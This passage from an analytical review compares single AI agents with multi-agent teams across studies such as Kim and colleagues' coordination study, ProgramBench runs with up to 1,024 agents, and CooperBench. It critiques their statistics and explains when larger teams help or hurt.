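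Outdated information caused similar trouble. In a matching problem, two neighbours running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told each other that they were pairing with someone else. Both of those pairings failed, but neither agent sent another message, and both finished unpaired. Larger groups have more opportunities for such mistakes, and any one of them can spoil the result. With stronger models, performance may not collapse until the network is larger, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse than the best models even in small networks.

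Large groups can do much better when a task needs mostly local adjustment. *MACRO-LLM* (2026) reports simulations in which agents controlled fleets of 8 to 32 vehicles, and every fleet settled into the target formation within 40 seconds. One measure of average error fell from 1.237 to 0.728 as the fleet grew, partly because more vehicles in a larger fleet had already settled while others were still adjusting. A few poorly placed vehicles barely change this average, whereas a few incompatible answers would make the group fail an AgentsNet problem.

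### Token use in web development teams

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents on eight web development tasks, including an online shop and a library system. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's book, which argues that adding people to a software project can reduce productivity. They used a Kimi K2 model and measured the average number of tokens per agent.

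They identify three regimes. In the "parallel-gain" regime, each added agent lowers the average number of tokens per agent. In the "coordination-efficient" regime, the average reaches its lowest point. This happened near eight agents on seven tasks and at six on the other. In the "coordination-dominated" regime, the average rises again. Total token use rose across all three regimes.

Wu and colleagues call the low point an empirical optimum, but it is an optimum only for tokens per agent. A simple invented model shows how little this reveals about the best team size. Suppose a project needs 32,000 tokens for shared planning, 4,000 for each agent and 1,000 for each pair of agents:

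| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 92,000 | 11,500 |
| 32 | 656,000 | 20,500 |

Tokens per agent are lowest at exactly eight agents. Adding agents up to that number divides the planning tokens among more of them, but beyond it the growth in tokens used for pairs of agents outweighs that reduction. Eight agents still use about two and a half times as many tokens in total as one, and the model doesn't include whether the website works, so the curve would look the same if seven of the eight agents contributed nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't capture quality or speed, and they don't report how well the applications worked at each team size.

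They also propose a star-shaped team with a coordinator at the centre. On five tasks, it completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an established framework for teams with fixed roles. It made fewer model calls (10 rather than 15) but used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. In a comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the star-shaped team completed 85.7% and Claude Code 82.0%. Token use was similar, but the team took about a third more time. These tests compare whole systems and don't vary the number of agents, so they don't show that the star network makes larger teams worthwhile.

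### Teams that learn their own network

In the experiments so far, a designer chose the network. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to organise its own teams, and the agents can change the network as they work. One agent, the "CEO", hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. They communicate through direct messages and channels, and each agent can follow a channel in full, see only previews or mute it.

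Training rewarded the team's combined result under a time limit, without judging each agent's contribution. During training, teams developed hierarchies. In software tasks, the share of specialists hired as leads rose from about 1% to 11%, and these leads became the hubs for their teams' information. The share of runs with peer review rose from 40% to 67%.

After training, teams with up to eight specialists beat a single copy of the same model on 12 of 16 tests and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% to 39.0%, but teams didn't help on coding tests. The ability to use the network seems to depend on training. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same harness, each scored lower as a team than alone on 12 of the 16 tests.

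Much of the benefit came from extra computation. When a single agent could write as many tokens as the team, it achieved about four-fifths of the gain, and eight independent attempts followed by a selection step reached similar average scores. The team's clearer advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated that it reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent with extended thinking and nearly twice as fast as the independent attempts.

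## One agent against a team on tasks with tools

Most experiments on voting, debate and networks use questions that a model can answer in one response. An agent with tools takes many steps, and each step can change the situation it faces next. Two correct agents can outvote a third that gets a maths problem wrong, but if an agent deletes the wrong file, every later step starts from the damaged folder. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that single-response tests are a poor guide to how teams perform with tools. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on tasks that take many steps, in which agents start without some of the relevant information and do better if they change their plans as they learn more.

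### The set-up

An early version of the study, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one arrangement of agents. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four benchmarks, and five arrangements: a single agent and independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), adds two programming benchmarks, which brings the total to 260 configurations. The strongest models in the main experiments were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

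Every team had three workers, and some also had an orchestrator, so no team had more than four agents. All arrangements used the same tools and task instructions. In the decentralised teams, the agents debated for three rounds. For the independent agents, a final step only combined their outputs, without a vote, so their results don't show how well sampling and voting would work on these tasks.

### Results on six benchmarks

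| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answering financial analysts' questions | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | about 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | about 21% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | about 56% (independent) |
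| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks on a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |

The figures in the last two rows are averages over nine models, calculated from the scores that Kim and colleagues report for each model.

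The study's headline percentages are relative changes. The 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is a rise of 28 percentage points, and the 70.0% loss on PlanCraft is a fall of 40 points. Across the four original benchmarks and all four kinds of team, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The early version reports an average change of −3.5%, with a 95% interval from −18.6% to +25.7%. The minus sign is probably a mistake, because the middle of that interval is +3.5% and the separate results also average slightly above zero.

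Kim and colleagues use two traces, or step-by-step records, to explain why the results differ so much. In the PlanCraft trace, a single agent making a diorite wall looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigns the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two workers add nothing, because the third can look up the recipe and see the inventory itself. Longer crafting tasks are no easier to share, because each step uses up materials and so changes what the next step can do.

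In the Finance Agent trace, the task is to judge a planned merger. A single agent consults one source after another but doesn't research broadly enough. A centralised team divides the research among three workers, none of whom has to wait for another's result.

This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how easily a task divides. Its "domain complexity" score is almost the same for Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419), although teams did very well on the first and very badly on the second. Kim and colleagues also propose that teams should do worse than one agent when the score is above about 0.40, but Finance Agent is slightly above that value. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much performance fell when teams attempted the benchmark. The explanation also doesn't easily account for BrowseComp-Plus, where centralised teams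 gained almost nothing even though searching many web pages looks easy to divide.

### What the matched budgets held equal

Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens between the single agent and the teams, at an average of 4,800 per trial. They also report coordination overheads of 58% to 515%, and in one passage they describe these as teams using 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. The two statements can't both be true of the same tokens.

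The overheads turn out to be increases in turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response. A hybrid team took 44.3 turns and a single agent 7.2, and (44.3 − 7.2) / 7.2 is 515%. The other overheads follow from the same calculation:

| Arrangement | Average turns | Reported overhead | Tokens relative to one agent, implied by success per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
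| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 1.3 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 2.9 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 4.8 |

The last column suggests that teams used more tokens than single agents. It is based on the study's figures for successes per 1,000 tokens, which are 67.7 for one agent and 13.6 for hybrid teams. The unit must be wrong, since 1,000 tokens are too few to complete 67 tasks, but the ratios may still be sound. If they are, hybrid teams used almost five times as many tokens as single agents, because they succeeded almost as often. To fit their extra turns into the same budget of 4,800 tokens per trial, hybrid teams would have had to average about 110 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for a single agent.

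The limits on steps don't look equal either. According to the main text, single agents received extra rounds of reasoning to make up for having no other agents to work with, but the technical appendix gives a single agent at most 10 iterations. A decentralised team had 27 in total, with three iterations for each of three agents in each of three rounds, and the workers in a centralised team could use up to 45.

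If teams did have more computation than the single agent, the 28-point gain on Finance Agent may partly reflect extra searching, since a single agent allowed 45 iterations might have read many of the same documents. The losses on PlanCraft would also be harder to attribute to a shortage of computation for the team as a whole. Each worker may still have had too few steps at a time, because workers in centralised teams had to report back after three iterations, and crafting an item can take more steps than that.

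### The regression and the 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression equation that predicts a new configuration's score from its measured properties, including the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single-agent baseline and several measures of coordination. Some of the equation's 20 parameters represent interactions, in which the effect of one property depends on another.

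The threshold comes from the interaction between the number of agents and the baseline. Let B be the single agent's score on the task, measured in standard deviations above the average. In the early version, the direct effect of adding agents, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to

0.063 − 0.408 · B.

This is positive when the single agent does poorly and negative when it does well. It crosses zero at B = 0.154, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. (The average single-agent score was 46.6%, and B = 0.154 is above the average, so it should correspond to a score slightly above 46.6%.) They argue that as the single agent improves, a team's coordination overhead stays much the same, while there are fewer failures for the team to fix.

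The original data do not determine the threshold precisely. Single agents scored 31.8% and 34.9% on the two benchmarks where the best teams gained most, and 56.8% and 62.9% on the other two. Any threshold between 35% and 56% would separate the benchmarks equally well.

The statistical support is also weaker than it first appears. An ordinary regression treats all 260 configurations as independent, although they come from only six benchmarks. The later version adds a cluster-robust test, which allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Under this test, the interaction between baseline and agent count has a p-value of 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. After a correction for testing 19 hypotheses at once, it is 0.084.

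Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe the threshold as confirmed, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.018. Those values are for the baseline's own term in the equation, so they show only that the single agent's score helps predict scores in general. The claim that extra agents help less when the baseline is high depends instead on the interaction. A related interaction, between the baseline and a measure of error amplification, does pass the cluster-robust test (p = 0.030), which gives some support for a ceiling.

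### Checking the threshold on programming tasks

SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench offer a more direct check. According to Kim and colleagues, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of validation configurations on these two benchmarks. Their published scores allow a count of every comparison between a team and a single agent with the same model:

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Comparisons | Team higher | Equal | Team lower |
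|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 45% or more | 24 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Below 45% | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 45% or more | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench | Below 45% | 24 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Teams scored lower than the single agent in 34 of the 36 comparisons where the single agent scored at least 45%. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and between 30% and 55% in teams. Where the single agent scored below 45%, teams scored higher in only 23 of 36 comparisons. GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to between 25% and 35% in teams on SWE-bench, but on Terminal-Bench teams improved on the weaker single agents only half the time. A high single-agent score is therefore a good reason not to use a team on these benchmarks, but a low score is only weak evidence that a team would help.

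The 94% figure is consistent with a more generous comparison that counts only the best of the four teams for each model and benchmark. The threshold is then right in 17 of 18 cases. But the best of four scores is often high by luck. If the single agent and all four teams were equally good and their scores varied independently, one of the teams would come first about 80% of the time, ignoring ties. Correct predictions of no gain are therefore much more impressive than correct predictions of a gain, because the single agent had to match or beat all four teams.

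Luck matters here because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each programming benchmark, so each task changes a score by five percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 70% on SWE-bench has a 95% interval from 50% to 90%. Only one team beat a single agent with a high baseline, and it did so by one task (GPT-5, 70% against 65%). A single agent that was lucky on 20 tasks will also have a high baseline, which makes teams look worse by comparison. This probably explains only part of the loss. Among models with a baseline of at least 45% on SWE-bench, single agents averaged 68% and teams 56%, and most of the baselines were well above 45%.

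The ceiling concerns how well a model does on a particular task. A more capable model can still benefit from a team if the task is hard enough. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | One agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 35% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
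| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 36% | 40% |

The two Gemini models did better in every kind of team than alone, although both have higher capability scores than any model in the main experiments. A threshold like this would not rule out gains from teams of AI researchers on problems that one agent rarely solves. The journal version presents the threshold as a practical selection rule. This is a more modest claim than the one in the early version, which described its regression as "the first universal equation for agentic systems".

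### The tool penalty and the choice of arrangement

Kim and colleagues also report that teams suffer more as the number of tools grows. They reason that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little room to learn and use many tools. Their evidence is a negative interaction between the number of tools and efficiency, which they define as a system's success rate divided by the ratio of its turns to a single agent's.

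This interaction implies the opposite, because its negative coefficient means that more efficient arrangements lose more as tools are added, and the single agent is by far the most efficient. In the early version's example with 16 tools, the penalty is 2.46 for a single agent and 0.39 for a hybrid team, yet the text says the single agent has the smaller penalty. Other examples put raw values into an equation fitted to standardised ones, and one produces a penalty of 1,159 for a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The interaction is also not statistically significant in the cluster-robust test (p = 0.205).

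The benchmark scores show little sign that teams do worse relative to single agents when a task has more tools. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on Workbench, which has 16 tools, while three of the four kinds of team did worse on Terminal-Bench, which has two. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and six benchmarks are too few to isolate the effect of the number of tools, so these results don't rule out that more tools hurt teams.

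The regression's other main use is to choose an arrangement for a new configuration. It identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, which Kim and colleagues had left out when fitting it. Random choice among five would be right 20% of the time, and a regression using only model capability was right 54% of the time. But the held-out configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest. The regression's predictions for a held-out model could therefore draw on other models' results, in which centralised teams did better on Finance Agent and a single agent did better on PlanCraft.

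The equation predicted the wrong best arrangement for all three newer models. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best, at 56%, but they scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did best with each model. It also predicted that single agents would score 52.1%, but they scored between 34% and 45%.

Adding the programming benchmarks also reduced the share of variance in held-out scores that the equation explained, from 51.3% in the early version to 37.3% in the later one. Including the coordination measures raised this share from 43.1% to 51.3% in the early version, but only from 36.0% to 37.3% in the later one. These measures may work mostly as labels for the five arrangements. In the early version, the overheads in the regression range from 0 to 515%. These limits are exactly the averages for single agents and hybrid teams, which suggests that every configuration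 with the same arrangement received the same value.

Two other claims weakened between versions. The early version reported that the equation explained 89% of the variance on benchmarks excluded from the fit, and presented this as evidence that the findings would generalise. The later version describes predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark as a challenge. The early version also reported that a weak Claude orchestrator with strong Claude workers scored 42% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 32% for an all-strong team. In the later version, the all-strong team scores 43%, so the mixed team no longer has an advantage.

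### The 17-fold error amplification

In the study, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. In their January 2026 article for Google Research, Kim and colleagues define error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A reader could easily conclude that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

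The early version defined the error amplification of 17.2 as a ratio of failure probabilities, which is impossible with the success rates it reported. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks over the four original benchmarks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.9 times as often. Independent teams failed on 63.0%, about 1.2 times as often, and centralised teams on 53.7%, almost the same as one agent. The later version uses 17.2 only for errors in the traces, measured from the tokens that agents write, and gives a separate amplification of between 1.1 and 1.3 for whole tasks.

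An orchestrator may still catch some mistakes. Kim and colleagues classified errors, drawing on a failure taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. In centralised teams, agents left out previously established information in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%, and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised teams. On average, though, centralised teams completed no more tasks than single agents, so losses elsewhere must have offset any gain from catching mistakes.

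### The number of agents

The study provides more evidence about how agents are arranged than about team size, although its title refers to scaling. The number of agents had no significant effect by itself in the regression, but it varied only from one to four and depended on the arrangement, because centralised teams have an orchestrator and independent teams don't. The regression therefore cannot separate the effect of a fourth agent from the effect of having an orchestrator.

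Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the number of turns T grows with the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724.

By the formula, doubling the number of agents in a large team would multiply the turns by about 3.3. The paper concludes that a fixed budget limits teams to three or four agents in practice. But the formula comes from averages for the five arrangements, and with three agents, an independent team took 11.4 turns while a decentralised one took 26.1. Much of the apparent growth in turns with team size could therefore come from how much the agents communicate.

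Their only test of larger teams, with up to nine agents, used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven agents, which is hard to reconcile with a practical limit of three or four. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. This fits the idea that better models need smaller teams, but two models from one company are not much evidence.

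### Other comparisons at equal budgets

In most other work too, teams have only a small advantage when a single agent can use the same resources. Tran and Kiela found this with equal reasoning tokens, though their tests required chaining facts together, not using tools. In *Are you paying an AI 'swarm tax'?*, a press article about that work, Tran suggests choosing based on the bottleneck. A single agent is often enough if the difficulty is the depth of reasoning, while a team is easier to justify if the relevant material is scattered or a long context has degraded.

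Zarov and colleagues' trained teams kept a small lead, about a fifth of their original gain, over a single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the team. That lead may come from training the model to coordinate, which Kim and colleagues didn't do. They also used the same prompts across models, and they acknowledge that prompts tailored to each arrangement could have changed the results.

Kim and colleagues also cite a precedent for their finding that strong models gain less from teams. Gao and colleagues (2025) found that teams helped less as models improved and that the strongest models often beat teams. Splitting a task between agents can do much more harm than Kim and colleagues' averages on SWE-bench suggest. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them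 share a task. She attributes the loss to poor coordination, since the same agents can program well alone.

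## Coding experiments that vary the number of agents

On the programming tasks that Zhan and colleagues used in September 2026, teams kept improving as they grew far beyond the nine agents that Kim and colleagues tested. In experiments with two to five agents on much smaller programming tasks, extra agents have often slowed the work down or broken it.

### Rebuilding a program without its source code

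*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild 200 open-source programs. The Microsoft experiment used five of these tasks. In each task, an agent receives the user documentation and the finished program, which it can run but not read. The agent has six hours to write new source code that behaves the same way, in any programming language and without internet access.

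To score the result, Yang and colleagues had another agent try varied inputs on each original program and turn the observed outputs into tests. The median program has 770 tests, which the agents doing the task never see. When nine models attempted the tasks alone in May 2026, none passed all the tests for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

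Zhan and colleagues measure the share of tests passed. Yang and colleagues advise using this measure only to compare systems with one another, because it doesn't reliably match the share of features that work. Gains at different team sizes are also difficult to compare, because going from 20% to 21% may be easier or harder than going from 50% to 51%.

Zhan and colleagues chose the five programs on which leading models had the lowest average scores. These were FFmpeg (video and audio), GROMACS (molecular simulation), pandoc (document conversion), the PHP interpreter and ctags (source code indexing). They have between 104,000 and 2.8 million lines of code, while the median program in the benchmark has about 8,600.

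### How the workers coordinate

Every worker receives the same prompt, apart from its own ID, and repeats five steps:

1. It reads the task, the other workers' progress and their findings, and runs the original program to see what remains to be built.
2. It claims a piece of work, such as the conversion of tables, and announces the claim.
3. It writes the code in its own copy of the project.
4. It runs the original and the new version on the same inputs and fixes any differences.
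5. It merges its code into the team's main version, posts a summary and starts again.

If the merge fails because another worker changed the same lines, the worker brings in the latest main version, resolves the conflict and rechecks its work. No worker has to wait for the others to finish a round.

Instead of an orchestrator, workers rely on a shared Git workspace, messages and shared notes. Git records every change to a project and detects when two changes overlap. Workers can message each other directly or use one channel for the whole team. The notes include approaches that failed, so nobody repeats them. Anthropic's compiler project, with 16 agents, also used Git and let workers choose their own tasks.

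Most notes are limited to 100 characters, with longer explanations available on request. The limit matters because every worker receives every note. If each of 1,024 workers posted four 100-character notes an hour, every worker would have to read roughly 100,000 tokens an hour, and the model can take in only 272,000 tokens at once.

### Results from 1 to 1,024 agents

All the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and every team had six hours.

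| Programs | Number of agents | Tests passed | Doublings | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five | 1 → 8 | 19.31% → 20.68% | 3 | 0.5 points |
| Average of five | 8 → 32 | 20.68% → 26.52% | 2 | 2.9 points |
| Average of five | 32 → 128 | 26.52% → 28.78% | 2 | 1.1 points |
| pandoc | 1 → 128 | 33.89% → 50.94% | 7 | 2.4 points |
| pandoc | 128 → 1,024 | 50.94% → 55.06% | 3 | 1.4 points |

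Eight agents did only slightly better than one, and most of the average gain came between 8 and 32 agents. An experiment that stopped at eight would have suggested that extra agents are almost useless on these tasks.

On pandoc, the first 127 extra agents added 17 points, or one point for every seven or eight agents. The next 896 added four points, or one for every 217 agents.

Pandoc also benefited more from extra agents than the other programs did. If its runs are the same ones that went into the five-program average, the other four gained only about 1.1 points per doubling up to 128 agents. A team of 1,024 might have gained less on those four than on Pandoc.

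The largest team had its full 1,024 agents available to add features for only about three and a half hours. To reduce clashes over who would do what, the harness launched one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so the team took about an hour and 45 minutes to reach full size. Forty-five minutes before the deadline, the harness sent workers an instruction to stop starting new features and finish merging. A longer run might have favoured the large team more.

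The staggered start also makes the early speed comparison less certain. The 128-agent team passed 30% on pandoc one half-hourly checkpoint before the 32-agent team, but it had at most about 60 agents running at that point. The two teams were the same size for the first 15 minutes, and by the half-hour mark the larger team's agents had worked only about 30% longer in total than the smaller team's. The speed gap may partly be luck, so it is a poor basis for estimating the parallelism exponent used in forecasts.

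### What the comparison leaves out

Zhan and colleagues report no repeated runs, measure of spread, token totals or costs. A four-point gain between two runs on one program could be partly chance, but the steady rise over several team sizes is harder to attribute to chance.

Single agents rarely kept working for six hours, so the harness sent the lone agent a message to look for more work whenever it tried to stop. Idle team members received a similar message. These messages make the comparison between a team and a single agent fair in one respect, since a team might otherwise have won only because the lone agent stopped early.

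But the experiment didn't control for the larger teams' extra computation, for example by giving a single agent many more hours, or by having a group of agents each rebuild the program separately and submitting the best version. Cooperation probably matters for programs this large, because separate agents would all build many of the same basic features, while agents in a team can build different ones and merge them.

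### How larger teams divided the work

With eight workers, cooperation mostly meant deciding who would build what. On GROMACS, workers agreed on a common interface and then separately wrote commands that fit it. On FFmpeg, one worker switched to a complementary task after finding that its plan overlapped with another worker's.

With 32 workers, more of the effort went into combining contributions. On the PHP task, several workers had approved a piece of code before another worker found a case in which it failed. The workers who had approved it withdrew their approval, its author fixed it, and a worker merged it after a second review.

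With 128 agents, workers chose reviewers who had experience with the relevant code and returned to them later. Two workers on pandoc also agreed on a procedure, which others adopted, in which the worker who wrote a branch tested it and another worker checked and merged it. After some failures, workers changed the procedure so that the reviewer did all the updating, testing and merging.

With 1,024 agents, several workers specialised in merging other workers' code. A worker could ask a few of these integrators for help, hand its code to the first one that replied and cancel the other requests. If a worker's attempt failed, another with the same technical speciality could take over.

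Zhan and colleagues present these behaviours as forms of cooperation that emerge with scale. They support this with examples but don't report how often each behaviour occurred at each team size. A team of 1,024 also produces far more activity than a team of eight, so even a rare behaviour is more likely to appear at least once. The prompt already told workers to claim areas and settle collisions by direct message, but it didn't assign specialised roles. Workers specialised in reviewing and merging anyway, which suggests that combining the work became a larger job as teams grew.

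### Up to five agents on small web applications

In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested much smaller teams. One agent wrote the outline of a web application with placeholders for the missing parts. Up to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 then claimed placeholders and filled them in at the same time, all editing the same document. In the comparison condition, the system filled in the parts one after another. There were 50 runs per condition for each of six applications, 600 in total.

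| Application | Sequential | Parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

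Parallel work was slower on the three applications for which it produced far more code. Pugachev points out that parallel agents took less time per character on five of the six applications, and concludes that the extra code explains the slowdowns better than coordination does. But users have to wait for the whole application, however much code it contains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the two conditions almost equal overall (56.5 for parallel, 56.0 for sequential), so the extra code brought little overall benefit. The extra code may also be a result of poor coordination, if agents working at the same time each wrote their own version of something they could have shared.

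The applications with slowdowns had many parts that depended on one another, such as displays that had to follow the same timer. This fits the idea that such work is hard to divide, although Pugachev judged the dependence only afterwards, by inspecting the generated code. The tasks also took only about a minute, including writing the outline and evaluating the result, which left little for parallel work to speed up.

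The shared document used a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which merges simultaneous edits and gives everyone the same text. This eliminated failed merges, but the merged code could still be wrong. Pugachev estimates from an inspection of 60 runs that 5–10% had conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate declarations.

### Two agents adding compatible features

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents related features to build in the same software. The benchmark has 652 pairs of features from 12 open-source libraries. Experienced programmers had checked that the features in each pair could work together. Each agent saw only its own feature and worked in its own copy of the project, but the two could send messages at any time. Afterwards, the evaluation software merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent built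 both features.

The following success rates come from the published counts:

| Model | One agent builds both | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Across all five models, pairs succeeded about 46% less often than single agents. Khatua and colleagues don't report whether the pairs finished sooner, so it is unclear whether any gain in speed might offset the lower success rate.

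Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded 20.4% of the time if they could communicate and 13.9% if they couldn't. After merge conflicts were repaired automatically where possible, both rates were 27.9%. Preventing most of the remaining failures would have taken more than agreeing on who would edit which lines.

In one case, two agents had to add different options to a function that groups items. One option controlled whether "CA" and "ca" counted as the same value. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and files. One agent correctly set the option's default to "False", but the other reported it as "True", and neither noticed the difference.

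Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brought another feature, as the main design implies, some decline was inevitable because every feature had to work. If each feature independently worked 83% of the time, which would match the two-agent result, all features would work in 57% of cases with three agents and 47% with four. The measured success rates are lower than this, which suggests that coordination also became harder. However, the test was small and its tasks came from only three groups. It is also unclear how many runs the percentages represent, because none corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 46.

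### Merge conflicts in public projects

Developers also run several agents on real software. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a maintainer can accept or reject. Two studies have used GitHub pull request records to measure how often these changes conflict.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in 2,807 projects, from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. To measure conflicts, they took one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and tried to merge the two. Among the pairs they could test, conflicts occurred in 19.8% of those from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and 41.7% of those from different products.

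If every pair had an independent 19.8% chance of conflict, a new pull request would conflict with at least one of five others 67% of the time, and with at least one of ten others 89% of the time. Real projects may have fewer conflicts if agents work on separate parts of the code.

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested 107,026 pull requests individually against the project's main version and found that 27.67% conflicted. The conflict rate was about 10% in the group with the smallest changes, where the median was two changed lines, and 32–33% in groups with medians between 46 and 185 lines. Smaller changes seem less likely to conflict, but the records can't show whether splitting a large change into small ones would reduce the total number of conflicts.

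The sample included only unmerged pull requests, so 27.67% isn't the conflict rate for agents' work in general. Git doesn't preserve the original conflict after a developer resolves it and merges the change. Ogenrwot and Businge also have no matched sample of human pull requests. They cite an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but those merges came from different projects and were selected differently.

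The records are good evidence that overlapping work by agents is common and often produces conflicts, but they can't show how much a project would have achieved with fewer agents. Pull requests can be open at the same time even if agents wrote them days apart. A developer may also have given two products the same task, intending to keep only one result. These competing attempts would often conflict, which could explain part of the higher conflict rate for different products. Outcomes also depend heavily on who submits the work. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, a study of 40,214 human and agent pull requests, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of whether a pull request was merged.

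Conflict rates also don't measure how much work the conflicts took to fix. In the Microsoft experiment, workers resolved conflicts as part of their normal routine and may have fixed some in minutes. But the rates leave out some of the damage, because Git detects only overlapping edits and would miss two changes that merge cleanly but make the program fail.

### Why larger teams helped in one experiment and hurt in others

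Task size probably explains much of the difference. The programs in the Microsoft experiment have thousands of files and many features that agents can build separately. A feature in CooperBench changes an average of 52 lines in 1.4 files, and Khatua and colleagues deliberately chose features that touch the same code. A single agent can easily build both features, so a second agent adds little capacity, but the two then have to coordinate.

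The scoring also differs. ProgramBench scores a team by the share of tests its program passes, so the team gets credit for each part that works, while CooperBench counts a pair as successful only if both features pass. If Zhan and colleagues had counted only programs that passed every test, every team size would have scored zero.

ProgramBench also lets workers who are unsure about a detail, such as a default setting, check it by running the original program. The two agents in CooperBench had to agree on such details without an original to consult, and they couldn't see the hidden tests. Most new software has no finished version to copy, so results from rebuilding existing programs may overstate how well large teams would do on original work.

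The Microsoft team could also merge early, inspect the combined program and fix it. CooperBench merged the changes only after both agents had finished, so neither could fix problems that appeared in the merged version. A harness that lets agents test their combined work might prevent some of those failures.

Finally, Zhan and colleagues used a newer and stronger model than the other two experiments. Stronger models may coordinate better, but CooperBench's results for older models give little support for this. After adjusting for task difficulty, pairs using GPT-5 kept 64% of the single agent's performance and pairs using MiniMax-M2 kept 46%, while pairs using the much weaker Qwen3-30B kept 68%. None of these experiments varied the model, task and harness separately, so they can't establish how much each contributed.

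## Reports from large projects built by parallel coding agents

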